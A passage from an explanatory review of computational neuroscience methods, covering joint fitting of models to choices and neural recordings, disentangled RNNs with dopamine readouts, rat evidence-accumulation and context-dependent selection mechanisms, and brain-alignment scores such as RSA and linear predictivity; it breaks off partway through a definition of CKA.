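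The scanner took 1,136 images of each person, which gives about 72 million voxel measurements for 300 choices. Dezfouli and colleagues scaled every voxel to a variance of 1. With λ = 1, reducing the neural loss by three parts in a million would lower the joint loss as much as going from random guesses to perfect prediction of a person's choices. They had too few subjects to set λ on separate data, so they chose it indirectly. They first trained on choices alone, leaving out one person at a time, to find how closely the network should fit the training choices to best predict the left-out person's choices. They then adjusted λ until the jointly trained network fit the choices that closely, which took three rounds. They wanted to use the fMRI data to select among networks that explain the choices about equally well.

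To interpret the fitted network, they asked how a reward at time *t*₁ changes the probability of an action at a later time *t*₂, and divided this effect among the voxels:

∂π(*t*₂)/∂*r*(*t*₁) = Σ over *v* of [∂π(*t*₂)/∂*u*ᵥ(*t*)] · [∂*u*ᵥ(*t*)/∂*r*(*t*₁)]

Here *u*ᵥ(*t*) is the predicted activity of voxel *v* at some time *t* between the reward and the action. In each product, the first factor is how the action probability varies with the voxel's activity, and the second is how that activity responds to the reward. This division among voxels is possible because there are far more voxels than units, so the network's state can normally be recovered from the predicted activity. In this model, the network's state drives both voxel activity and choices, and no voxel influences a choice. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the relationship between voxels and choices is correlational.

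The 1% of voxels with the largest contributions included parts of the striatum, the anterior cingulate cortex and the supplementary motor area, all of which Wunderlich's team had also linked to this task. Dezfouli and colleagues also report that the order in which the regions became active fits their known functions. That finding is less secure because the scanner took one image every 2.65 seconds, and in their main example 3.6 seconds pass between the reward and the next choice. The model also assumes the same blood-flow delay everywhere, so a region with a slower blood response could appear to become active later than it did.

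It is also unclear whether the fMRI data improved the model of the choices. In the published NIPS reviews of *Integrated accounts of behavioral and neuroimaging data* (2018), one referee accepted that brain data might distinguish between equally good models of behaviour, but found no comparison with a network fitted to behaviour alone to show that it had done so here. Another asked whether the network explained any computation, or was an elaborate way to find voxels related to both reward and action. The same referee wondered whether the network used part of its capacity for the choices and the rest for unrelated brain activity, the separation that Zdeblick later analysed. Agreement with the earlier maps is therefore reassuring about the method, but not evidence that joint fitting found a better mechanism than fitting the choices first.

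### Disentangled networks and dopamine

Even when a recurrent network fits well, its 48 units do not amount to a readable account of learning. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, designed a network whose state is easier to interpret. Their disentangled RNN has five latent variables, each with its own small network for updating it, and it has to pay for the information it uses. Every latent variable, and every input to an update rule, passes through an information bottleneck. The bottleneck multiplies the value *z* by a learned number *m* and adds Gaussian noise with a learned variance *s*. Its cost at each step is the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and a standard Gaussian:

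cost = ½(*m*²*z*² + *s* − 1 − log *s*)

With *m* = 0 and *s* = 1, the bottleneck is closed, so it transmits only noise and incurs no penalty. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.01, it is open and transmits *z* almost exactly, with a penalty of about 2.3 nats when *z* is 1. Training minimises the choice loss plus a weighted sum of these penalties, so a bottleneck tends to stay open only if the information it transmits improves the predicted choices enough to outweigh its penalty.

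Miller and colleagues tested the network on choices from a simulated Q-learner, the usual name for a learner like the two in the example. After the network was trained on 1,000 sessions of 500 trials, two of its five latent variables had open bottlenecks. These two closely followed the learner's two stored values, and each changed only after choices of its own arm. They were centred on 0, while the learner's values were centred on 0.5, but this shift does not affect the choices. The network also recovered the different variables and update rules of a second simulated learner, which keeps an average of recent rewards and a preference between the arms.

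In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) added a dopamine readout, a small feed-forward network that receives the latent variables and the current choice and reward. They first fitted the core (the latent variables and their update rules) and the choice readout to the choices alone. They then froze the core and fitted only the dopamine readout. They therefore used the dopamine data to test the core, not to fit it. This is closer to model-based fMRI with a learned model and a flexible readout than to minimising the joint loss.

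In a test with a simulated Q-learner, reward prediction errors replaced dopamine measurements. Two latent variables again resembled the learner's stored values. The dopamine readout used the same two variables, and its output varied with choice and reward as a prediction error should. Jain and colleagues then analysed recordings from mice that chose between two arms while an optical fibre measured dopamine-neuron activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They compared the network with differential forgetting Q-learning (DFQ), in which the value of the unchosen arm fades at its own rate. A naive baseline ignored earlier trials and predicted the average dopamine response to reward or to no reward.

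| Model | Choice score (higher is better, chance is 0.5) | Dopamine error (mean squared, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFQ fitted to choices only | 0.6168 | 2.9351 |
| DFQ fitted to dopamine only | 0.5 | 1.6721 |
| Naive baseline | 0.5 | 2.2181 |
| Disentangled RNN | 0.6023 | 1.6553 |

The disentangled RNN is the only model in the table that does well on both measures, but it is not clearly the best on either. Its dopamine error is 1% below that of the DFQ model fitted to dopamine, and Jain and colleagues give no error bars. It predicts choices slightly less well than the DFQ model fitted to choices. The chance level of 0.5 suggests that the choice score is the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the mouse's actual choice. If so, the DFQ model fitted to choices assigns about 11 times more probability to a run of 100 choices than the disentangled RNN does.

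The dopamine comparison also favours the network, which has a readout trained on dopamine, whereas the DFQ model in the first row was trained only on choices. The DFQ model's dopamine error is worse than the naive baseline's. A fairer comparison would give the same choice-fitted DFQ model a trained dopamine readout. The network's 25% advantage over the naive baseline is also hard to interpret, because only the network's readout has access to which arm the mouse chose. Part of the gain could come from the current choice rather than from the network's memory.

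Jain and colleagues emphasise that the same latent variables were used for choices and dopamine. They reopened all the latent bottlenecks before fitting the dopamine readout, so in principle it could have used other variables. But the bottlenecks on those other variables had been closed while the core learned to predict choices. In the Q-learner network of Miller and colleagues, latent variables with closed bottlenecks stayed near zero throughout. If the same happened here, the other variables contained little that the readout could use, and the overlap is largely a consequence of the training procedure. Training the core on both signals at once could have opened an extra latent variable for dopamine alone, so finding none would have been more informative.

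Keeping recordings out of the fit has the advantage that they can still serve as an independent test of the model. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks on behaviour alone, to reproduce both the correct responses and the characteristic errors that humans and animals make in a cognitive task. The resulting dynamics matched qualitative features that earlier studies had reported in macaque recordings. Detailed behavioural data can thus narrow the set of candidate models before any neural data are used, although several candidates may still agree qualitatively with the recordings.

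### When neural data change the inferred model

DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024) compared joint fits with fits to choices alone in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*. Rats heard one stream of clicks from the left and another from the right, and earned a reward by turning to the side with more clicks. The data included 37,179 choices by 11 rats and recordings of 141 neurons in the frontal orienting fields (FOF), the posterior parietal cortex (PPC) and the anterior-dorsal striatum (ADS).

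Their model has a single latent variable, *a*, the accumulated evidence for going right. Apart from noise and a correction for clicks in quick succession, it changes according to

d*a* = κ*a* d*t* + (right clicks − left clicks)

and stops changing if it reaches a bound on either side. When κ is zero, every click counts equally. When κ is negative, the accumulator leaks and early clicks fade. When it is positive, the accumulator is unstable and the effect of early clicks grows. For instance, if κ is −1 per second, a click one second before the end has 0.37 times the effect of a click at the end, and if κ is +1, it has 2.7 times the effect. The final value of *a* determines the choice, except on a small fraction of trials when the rat responds at random. Each neuron's firing rate is a smooth, always positive function of *a*, with its own slope and a baseline that varies over the trial. DePasquale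 and colleagues maximised the probability of the spikes and choices together, so the assumed noise in each determined its weight and they did not have to set λ by hand.

In fits to the choices alone, κ did not differ significantly between the three groups of rats, but adding the spikes separated the groups. The joint fits gave leaky accumulators for the PPC and ADS data, with the ADS close to perfect accumulation. For the FOF data they gave an unstable accumulator with a low bound, which settles on a side early and ignores later clicks. The choice-only fits attributed most of the variability to the perception of individual clicks, while the joint fits attributed more to the starting value of *a* and to continuous drift during the trial.

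DePasquale and colleagues also tested the models on held-out choices. For the FOF, the joint model's log-likelihood was almost 50% better than that of the choice-only model, and its accuracy was 6% higher. Only the joint model could use the spikes from the test trial, so this improvement does not mean that the joint fit had found better parameters for predicting behaviour. A more informative comparison is with a logistic regression that received each neuron's spike count and the final difference in clicks. The regression did significantly worse than the joint model, so the accumulator captured something about the timing of spikes that is missing from total counts.

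The new values of κ may not describe the rats' decisions, because the model for each region assumes that the region's accumulator alone determines the choice. If the three regions have different accumulators, that assumption can hold for at most one of them. DePasquale and colleagues suggest that several accumulators combine to produce the behaviour, for example a leaky one and an unstable one whose biases cancel, and that noise within each region averages out across the brain. A model containing all the regions at once could test this, but they had not yet built one. The extra noise could also come from activity unrelated to the evidence, since *a* is the only variable that can capture unexplained fluctuations shared by several neurons.

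No rat contributed recordings from more than one region, so differences between regions could partly be differences between rats. One rat supplied 38 of the 48 ADS neurons and another 16 of the 25 PPC neurons. This is less of a concern for the FOF result, because fits to individual FOF rats gave qualitatively similar parameters. The result also agrees with an earlier experiment in which inactivating the FOF made the rats' choices depend more on late clicks, as expected if the region favours early ones. However, a previous analysis had described the FOF as converting an accumulator's value into a nearly all-or-none signal for left or right. The evidence rarely changes sides in this task, so that account and the unstable accumulator predict similar firing, and DePasquale and colleagues conclude that telling them apart will take further experiments.

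DePasquale and colleagues also used the recordings to test whether the recorded neurons in a region share a single accumulator or each have their own, with its own noise. On held-out data, the model with separate accumulators did better for the ADS, and the shared one did slightly better for the FOF. Choices alone could not have distinguished the two models, because one choice per trial cannot show how neurons vary together. However, at most five neurons were recorded at once, so the comparison covers a very small sample of each region.

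*Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* also reports differences between regions, but it considers other candidate mechanisms. It describes two circuits in which neurons fire one after another and pass the evidence along. One circuit encodes the evidence in the relative activity of two competing chains of neurons, and the other in the position of a bump of activity in the network. Recordings from four brain regions during an accumulation task were consistent with different circuits in different regions. A single recording site may therefore not reveal the mechanism behind an animal's choices.

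### Which kinds of joint model yield a mechanism

Researchers use the term "joint model" for methods with quite different aims. *Joint modelling of brain and behaviour dynamics with artificial intelligence* (Mathis and Mathis, 2025) sorts these methods by what they optimise into discriminative, generative and contrastive families.

Discriminative models are usually decoders, which predict behaviour, such as hand velocity, from neural activity. They can be excellent for controlling a prosthetic device, but as evidence about mechanisms, they mainly show that the recording contains information about the behaviour. Mathis and Mathis warn that a decoder with 99% accuracy might rely on transformations that no brain could plausibly perform.

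Generative models reconstruct the recordings from latent variables. LFADS, for example, uses a recurrent network to infer the path of a neural population's state on each trial, along with possible inputs from outside it. Another type, the switching linear dynamical system, divides activity into periods that each follow a simple linear rule. A generative model yields a testable mechanism when its equations state how the latent variables change and how they produce the data, as in the accumulator model of DePasquale and colleagues. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain* similarly uses a switching system to express three rival hypotheses in one framework: a single accumulator, two independent accumulators in a race, and two that influence each other. Flexible generative models are harder to interpret. Mathis and Mathis note that variational autoencoders, which include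 LFADS, do not in general guarantee identifiable latent variables unless researchers add constraints.

A generative model may also be joint across tasks, without involving behaviour. *JEDI* (2026) fits recurrent networks to recordings from several tasks together and learns how the networks' connection weights vary from task to task. In recordings from the motor cortex of reaching monkeys, it infers dynamics from the neural activity alone. Sharing information across tasks may help when recordings are limited, but the method does not require the inferred variables to predict an animal's choices.

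Contrastive models learn to place related moments close together in a latent space and unrelated ones far apart, without reconstructing the data. In CEBRA, the main example in the review, researchers can define "related" by closeness in time or by a behavioural label such as the animal's position. Using a label directly tests whether it has anything to do with the recorded activity, because the latent space collapses into a diffuse cloud if it does not. Under certain conditions, CEBRA's latent variables are identifiable up to a linear transformation, so repeated fits to the same data give equivalent results.

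That guarantee covers the variables, not the steps that compute them. Suppose one fit returns the values of two arms, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, and another returns their sum and difference. These count as the same solution because they are linear transformations of each other. But the brain might store one value per arm, or it might store an overall level and a preference, and these hypotheses predict different effects when an experimenter disturbs one variable. A contrastive fit can supply consistent candidate variables for such a hypothesis. To test a mechanism, researchers must also specify how the variables change and which of them drives the choice.

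### Flexible readouts, unequal data and the weight

A readout can hide errors in a model of the state, just as a free offset made the two learners' dopamine signals identical. A neural-network readout can do far more than shift a signal. In the model of Jain and colleagues, the state holds something like the stored values, and the readout computes the prediction error from them. The best remedy is to restrict the readout to what is known about the measurement, such as one positive scale factor for all trial types, and to fit it on some conditions and keep it fixed for the others. If a flexible readout is unavoidable, every rival model should have the same one. A control readout that receives only the current choice and reward would then show how much of the score depends on the state.

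Large differences in the amount of data are also common outside fMRI. In the rat experiment, each trial gave one choice but a spike count from every recorded neuron every 10 milliseconds. Dividing each loss by its number of measurements stops the larger dataset from dominating the fit just because it is larger, though this treats a single choice as no more informative than a single voxel reading. Researchers can also average voxels within regions, or estimate how correlated the noise is and give less weight to repeated information.

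*BRAID* (2025) fits the model in stages instead of minimising a single weighted loss. It first learns latent variables that predict behaviour, then fits a readout from them to neural activity, and can finally add latent variables for the neural activity that remains unexplained. The added variables can capture activity unrelated to the task without distorting the ones that predict behaviour. The drawback is that errors in predicting the neural signal no longer influence the behavioural variables, so fitting that signal cannot help to choose between models that predict behaviour equally well.

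When researchers do use a weight λ, they can check whether a conclusion depends on it by repeating the fit over a wide range of values and comparing the held-out choice score, the held-out neural score and the inferred mechanism at each. If the neural score improves only when the choice score gets worse, the model has not found a single state that accounts for both the choices and the neural signals. The model may be too simple, the readout may be wrong, or, as the rat recordings suggest, the recorded region may follow a different process from the one that determines the animal's choice.

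## Telling apart recurrent networks that solve the same task

Joint fitting is limited to the mechanisms that the fitted model can express. Many researchers instead get candidate mechanisms by training recurrent networks on an animal's task, without any data from the animal, and then check whether the networks' activity resembles recordings. One trained network is not enough for this, because training does not always lead to the same mechanism. The 30 parity networks had circuits of different sizes, and networks trained on other tasks can also differ in how they compute.

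*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* mapped these differences in 400 networks for each of three tasks. In one task, a network receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was stronger, so it has to remember the strength of the first. Some networks did this with fixed points, states that a network stays in when no input arrives, and each pulse strength led to a different one. Others settled into a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states, with a different loop for each strength.

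The study also reduced each network's dynamics to a small graph of the states it passes through and the inputs that move it between them. In the task of reproducing a time interval, 93% of the networks had one of four graphs. A classifier given measurements of a network's activity on ordinary trials could predict its graph better than chance, but it confused two of the four. Those two differ only in what happens after the network responds, so recordings from ordinary trials would not separate them either. Unusual trials can expose such differences. For example, some networks respond a second time if an input pulse arrives after their first response.

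Networks trained to select evidence according to context varied much less, and only in degree. This could mean that the task has essentially one solution, or that training finds only one of several.

### Three ways to select evidence

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, studied this question in rats. Each trial began with a cue indicating which of two contexts applied. The rat then heard 1.3 seconds of brief tones, or pulses, averaging 40 per second, each from the left or the right and each either low or high. In the location context, it earned water by turning to the side with more pulses. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if there were more high pulses and left if there were more low ones. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses. The pulses came at random times that the experimenters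 knew exactly, which later allowed them to estimate the effect of a single pulse.

Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats, five with electrodes in the frontal orienting fields (FOF) and two in the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing the FOF on both sides impaired performance in three other rats. They treated the combined activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. During the sounds, the choice-related part of the activity moved along a nearly straight line, towards one end before a right turn and towards the other before a left turn. The line had almost the same direction in both contexts, differing by an average of 1.6°.

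Pagan and colleagues assume that this line is a line attractor, a continuous row of fixed points. Between pulses the state stays where it is on the line, so its position can store the evidence so far. A pulse may push the state off the line, and the state then relaxes back, possibly to a different point.

Two vectors determine how far a pulse finally moves the state along the line. The input vector **i** is the immediate change in activity that the pulse causes. The selection vector **s** depends on the connections within the network and specifies how far a push in each direction eventually moves the state along the line. In the linear approximation, activity near the line follows d**r**/d*t* = *M***r**, where the matrix *M* has one eigenvalue of zero and the rest have negative real parts. The component of **i** associated with the zero eigenvalue persists, and the others decay. The dot product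 **s** · **i** gives the size of the persistent component, which is the final movement along the line.

To solve the task, a pulse must move the state further when its feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the two movements is exactly

**s**ᵣ · **i**ᵣ − **s**ᵤ · **i**ᵤ = **s̄** · Δ**i**∥ + **s̄** · Δ**i**⊥ + Δ**s** · **ī**

Here *r* marks the relevant context and *u* the irrelevant one, a bar means the average over the two contexts, and Δ means the difference between them. The change in the input has a part parallel to the line (∥) and a part perpendicular to it (⊥). Pagan and colleagues call the three terms direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation.

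An invented two-dimensional example shows how the mechanisms differ. The first coordinate is the position along the line, and the second is the distance from it. Each table cell gives the value in the relevant context, then in the irrelevant one.

| Mechanism | Input vector | Selection vector | Position just after the pulse | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (0.5, 0.5); (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 0.5; −0.5 | 1; 0 |
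| Indirect input modulation | (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 0.5; 0.5 | 1; 0 |
| Selection vector modulation | (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1); (1, −1) | 0.5; 0.5 | 1; 0 |

All three mechanisms end with the relevant pulse counted and the irrelevant one ignored. With direct modulation, the gap between the contexts is 1 from the start. With the other two, it starts at 0 and grows to 1 as the state relaxes. In every row, the irrelevant pulse pushes the state off the line at first, so an observer could still decode the irrelevant evidence from the activity.

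Real networks can mix the mechanisms. Each network can be placed in a triangle, with a pure mechanism at each corner, according to how much each term contributes. Selection vector modulation requires the decision region itself to change its dynamics between contexts, whereas a change in the input could happen earlier, for instance in sensory areas.

### Networks that training does not produce

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units on a version of the task, from different random starting weights. Most ended up relying mainly on selection vector modulation. Mante and colleagues had found the same mechanism in 2013, in networks trained on a similar task for monkeys, and had proposed it as the leading candidate for the brain. Their way of linearising the networks could not have detected input modulation. Pagan and colleagues used an analysis that could detect it, and still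 found mainly selection vector modulation.

To build networks for the rest of the triangle, they started from a trained network and kept its recurrent connections, so its line attractors and selection vectors stayed the same. With these fixed, each of the three terms is a weighted sum of the network's input weights. They could then calculate input weights that make two terms zero and the third large, while ensuring that irrelevant pulses have no final effect. Combining such solutions gives any mixture of the three terms.

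The engineered networks performed the task with choice patterns similar to the rats'. Their activity, averaged over trials with similar evidence, also looked like the recordings from rats and monkeys, wherever the networks lay in the triangle. The resemblance between trained networks and monkey recordings therefore gave little reason to prefer selection vector modulation, since networks using the other mechanisms would have matched too.

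### What a single pulse does to neurons and choices

The three mechanisms are easier to distinguish by the time course of the response to a single pulse. For each neuron, Pagan and colleagues modelled the spike count in every 20-millisecond bin as a sum of effects of choice, context, time and recent pulses. This gave an estimated response to each kind of pulse in each context over the 0.65 seconds after the pulse. They projected the population's response onto the choice line, then subtracted the response when the pulse was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant. The slope of a straight line fitted to this difference over time is zero if the difference appears at once and stays constant, and positive if it grows. In the engineered networks, the slope reliably tracked the share of direct input modulation.

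The rats' slopes varied widely, although at least 70% of choices were correct in every session analysed. A rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency, so a rat may select the two kinds of evidence in different ways.

This variation should also show up in the choices. Suppose that a rat reads its position on the line when the sounds end, and that the gap between contexts grows towards its final size with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. For a pulse one second before the end, the gap reaches 99% of its final size, but for a pulse 0.1 seconds before the end, it reaches only 39%. The effect of context on a pulse's weight in the decision should therefore shrink towards the end of the sounds. If the gap appears at once, the effect should be the same for early and late pulses. In general, the behavioural curve should be the mirror image of the neural one, so their slopes should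 have opposite signs.

Pagan and colleagues measured the behavioural curve by using logistic regression to estimate how strongly the evidence in each 50-millisecond bin influenced the choice, and again subtracting one context from the other. They took the neural slopes from pulses in the first half of each trial and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half, so that shared noise could not produce a correlation. Across seven rats and two features, the correlation was −0.73 (*P* < 0.01), so the neural slope accounts for about half of the variation in the behavioural slope. The correlation was −0.71 for each feature alone, but with only seven rats this did not reach the usual threshold for significance (*P* < 0.1).

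Choices alone could have revealed part of this. The behavioural curves of 18 rats varied widely, and anyone who accepted the theory could have used them to estimate how quickly each rat selects evidence. But a rat that decides early and ignores later pulses would also produce a declining curve, even if it selected the relevant evidence immediately. The recordings make this explanation less likely, because they show the gap between contexts growing after individual pulses. They also show that irrelevant evidence reaches the frontal cortex and that the choice line keeps its direction across contexts, neither of which can be inferred from choices.

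An unstable accumulator, like the one DePasquale and colleagues found in the FOF, could also explain the correlation. It amplifies the effect of each pulse over time, so it would widen the gap between contexts even if the rat selected evidence immediately. It would also give early pulses more weight, so the neural and behavioural slopes would again be negatively correlated. Pagan and colleagues rule out this explanation by assuming a line attractor, on which the effect of a pulse stays constant once the state has settled. The size of the gap just after the pulse would be a better test than how fast it grows, because instability amplifies a gap that is there from the start, while slow selection starts with no gap.

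The pulse analysis also cannot separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, because both have the same positions on the line at both times in the table. So the recordings don't show whether context changes the decision region's own dynamics or the input it receives. Pagan and colleagues say that answering this will require estimates of the selection vector in each context, probably from larger simultaneous recordings. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also be mistaken for direct input modulation if they finished faster than the measurements could resolve.

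Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, addressed this remaining ambiguity with networks whose connections they could analyse fully. In a rank-one network, the recurrent connections compute a single weighted sum of the activity and feed it back along a single direction. The weights in that sum are the selection vector. Context can change how strongly each unit responds to an input but cannot change these weights, so a rank-one network can solve the task only by input modulation. By adding one more rank for each kind of evidence, Zhang and colleagues could build a network that used only selection vector modulation. The average trajectories of the two networks again looked similar. Zhang and colleagues used the differences between the networks' connections to derive new signatures of selection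 vector modulation, in single neurons and in populations, that experimenters could look for in recordings.

### Solutions without a line attractor

The triangle covers only networks whose line attractors point the same way in both contexts. If the lines rotate between contexts, as a study of monkey parietal cortex reported, a fourth term appears. The scheme does not apply to networks without a line attractor.

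Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found networks of this kind by penalising the usual solution. They trained a reference network, then trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty that increased with how well a weighted sum of the second network's activations could predict the reference network's. A penalty on predicting the second network from the reference would have been easy to evade, because the second network could keep the usual solution in some of its activity and fill the rest with unrelated fluctuations. They also excluded the activity that drives the output from the penalty, since two accurate networks have to share it.

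On context-dependent integration, all 40 networks trained without the penalty used line attractors, while the penalised networks used oscillations. In the unpenalised networks, activity in the two contexts occupied different regions of the activity space. In the first penalised network, the contexts differed in the shape of the path the activity followed.

The two kinds of network differed on several measurements. Activity in one standard network predicted activity in another almost perfectly, but predicted activity in the penalised networks much less well, though the penalty had partly guaranteed this. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the rules by which activity changes over time, also showed a large difference, and Qian and Pehlevan had not trained the networks to differ on that measure. A linear decoder could read the context from a standard network with high accuracy, but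 the first penalised network required a nonlinear one.

The networks also behaved differently under unfamiliar conditions. In a task that required remembering an angle, standard networks stored it in a ring of fixed points, while the first penalised network stored it in rotating activity. The penalised network was more accurate than the standard ones when both the noise and the memory demand were high, and less accurate when the memory demand was low. An experimenter could look for a similar pattern in animals without recording from them, although differences in motivation or attention might also affect accuracy on hard trials.

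For context-dependent choice, recordings favour the standard networks. Both the monkey and the rat data contain stable, linearly readable signals for the evidence, as the standard networks do, whereas estimates of the irrelevant evidence were often wrong in the penalised network. But this does not rule out oscillations in the brain. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network could devote one group of units to each solution and might still have realistic linear coding overall. Recordings dominated by the group using the standard solution would then show little sign of the oscillating group.

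### Memory networks and the cost of activity

Penalties can also represent constraints that a brain might face. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to receive a number and output it after a delay, while varying the relative penalties on strong connections and high activity. When strong connections were penalised more heavily, the best solution was a single persistent pattern of activity, much like a line attractor. When high activity was penalised more heavily, the network passed the number through a sequence of patterns and amplified it just in time for the output.

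Saving activity makes a network more sensitive to noise. Let *x*(*t*) be the activity at time *t* after an input of 1, and let *q*(*t*) be the change in the final output per unit of disturbance to each part of the network at that time. In a linear network that recalls the number correctly, *q*(*t*) · *x*(*t*) = 1 throughout the delay. If the activity has only a tenth of the size, the sensitivity must be able to reach ten times the level, and noise is amplified along with the signal. Added up over a delay of length τ, this gives

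*E*ₓ · *E*_q ≥ τ²

where *E*ₓ is the total squared activity and *E*_q the total squared sensitivity.

In the linear activity-saving networks optimised without regard to noise, the number of patterns in the connections grew as the penalty on activity increased, but a few patterns still accounted for most of the activity. The patterns that varied most were not the ones that influenced the output most. A researcher who kept only the largest patterns in a recording could therefore discard the most influential ones and wrongly conclude that the network was simple.

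To compare such solutions with a brain, Qian and Pehlevan used recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, which had to remember a left or right cue until a signal to respond. They trained networks to reproduce a single summary of the recordings, the average choice-related signal over time, and only until just after the response signal. Networks across a range of costs could do this, so the researchers needed further tests to separate them:

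- In the held-out response period, the networks with the strongest pressure to save activity let the signal decay too quickly, and those with the strongest pressure to save on connections did not let it decay at all.
- When the response signal came late or not at all, only networks trained with noise kept the choice stable, as the mice's neurons do.
- When the experimenters disturbed the networks during the delay, pushes along low-variance patterns could reverse the choice, and they did so more often the more a network saved activity. Earlier work had found that low-variance patterns in this region have a similarly large influence.

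Networks with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity did best across the three tests. They match the disturbance experiments only qualitatively, and other penalties might produce similar networks. But recordings from the held-out period, which were not used for fitting, clearly narrowed the range of solutions.

### Fitting a network to the errors

Training a network to be accurate does not teach it to make an animal's mistakes, so those mistakes contain information that the training doesn't use. Radmard and colleagues asked how much can be learned from such mistakes in a memory task with two coloured items. After a delay, a cue indicates one item, and the subject reports its colour. Most answers are close to the right colour, but some are close to the colour of the other item. People make these "swap errors" more often when the two items are close together.

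Training for accuracy did not produce swap errors, and Radmard and colleagues could not induce them in an accurate network by adding noise or moving the items closer together. They therefore borrowed a training objective from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples step by step. They trained the network so that, after the cue, its output turned into a sample from the desired distribution of answers, with one peak at each colour. This training needs far more data than experiments supply, so they used synthetic answers from a statistical model of swap errors. They tuned that model by hand to show typical patterns instead of fitting it to individual subjects.

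They then compared the networks with recordings that other researchers had made in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On correct trials, the monkeys' neurons represented the possible colours of each item as a ring in a plane. The planes for the two items were at right angles before the cue and rapidly became parallel once it appeared. Networks trained with swap errors at about the monkeys' rate showed the same rapid change. Networks trained for accuracy did not, and neither did networks trained with the new objective but without swap errors. The errors thus helped to select a mechanism that was also visible on correct trials.

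In a second version of the network, the items could appear at any location, and the cue specified the location. Training this version gave the pattern seen in the monkeys only when swaps were more common between nearby items, not when their rate was constant. But the monkeys saw their items at two fixed locations, so their recordings cannot directly test what the network does as the distance between items varies.

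Radmard and colleagues also predicted that swap errors are more common on trials in which the planes for the two items are closer to parallel before the cue. Only recordings can test this prediction.

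## Comparing network activations with brain recordings

The studies of recurrent networks looked for particular features in the recordings, such as a gap between contexts that grows over time. Networks that recognise images or process language are much larger, and researchers seldom know in advance which features to look for. Instead, they usually calculate a single score, called brain alignment, for how closely a network's activations resemble brain recordings. There are several ways to calculate this score, and each ignores different things.

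### From two sets of responses to one score

*How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, describes the standard procedure. Researchers present the same stimuli, such as 1,000 photographs, to a network and to a person or animal. They store the network's activations in a matrix *X*, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. They store the recorded responses in a matrix *Y*, which has the same rows but one column per neuron, electrode or voxel. The columns of the two matrices have no predefined correspondence, so researchers either fit a mapping from *X* to *Y* or compare the similarities between stimuli in *X* with those in *Y*.

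Linear predictivity uses a fitted mapping. On part of the stimuli, researchers find the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + α‖*W*‖²

so the prediction for each voxel is a weighted sum of the network's units. The second term is a penalty on large weights. Without it, a network with more units than there are stimuli could usually reproduce any set of responses exactly, including the noise. Researchers then apply the same weights to new stimuli and calculate, for each voxel,

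R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a recorded response, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the mean response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0 or less.

Linear predictivity is largely insensitive to how a network distributes information over its units, because the weights are free parameters. Doerig and colleagues note that a single unit could account for thousands of cells, and that simple features from an early layer could account for a high-level brain region. The score also doesn't fall when a network contains information that the brain lacks, provided the fit can give near-zero weights to the units carrying it.

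Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted mapping. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how differently the network responds to the two, often as 1 minus the correlation between their rows in *X*. They do the same for the brain with *Y*, and the score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr(*D*ₓ(*i*, *j*), *D*ᵧ(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs of stimuli *i* and *j*

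Suppose the stimuli are photographs of a cat, a dog and a car, and the responses are as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (three units) | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Brain (four voxels) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The network's responses to the cat and the dog have a correlation of 0.5, so their distance is 0.5. The distance between the cat and the car is 1.5, and between the dog and the car it is 2. In the brain, the corresponding distances are 0.2, 2 and 1.8. The correlation between the two lists is 0.91, mainly because both systems respond similarly to the two animals.

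Now suppose that the photographs show the cat and the dog on grass and the car on a road. A second network has only two units, one that responds to grass and one to roads. Its distances are 0, 2 and 2, which gives an RSA score of 0.99. This network has no information about animals or cars, yet it scores higher than the first network. A real study would need far more than three photographs, but adding more would not solve the problem if the animals were always on grass.

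RSA ignores the order of the units and, with this kind of distance, the overall strength of the response to each stimulus. But it is sensitive to the scale of individual units, which may not matter to the computation. Doerig and colleagues point out that multiplying a unit's activation by a constant and scaling down its outgoing connections to match doesn't change the network's output. The RSA score can still change, unless researchers reweight the units before comparing them.

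Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also avoids fitting a mapping. After subtracting the mean of each column from *X* and *Y*, researchers calculate

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

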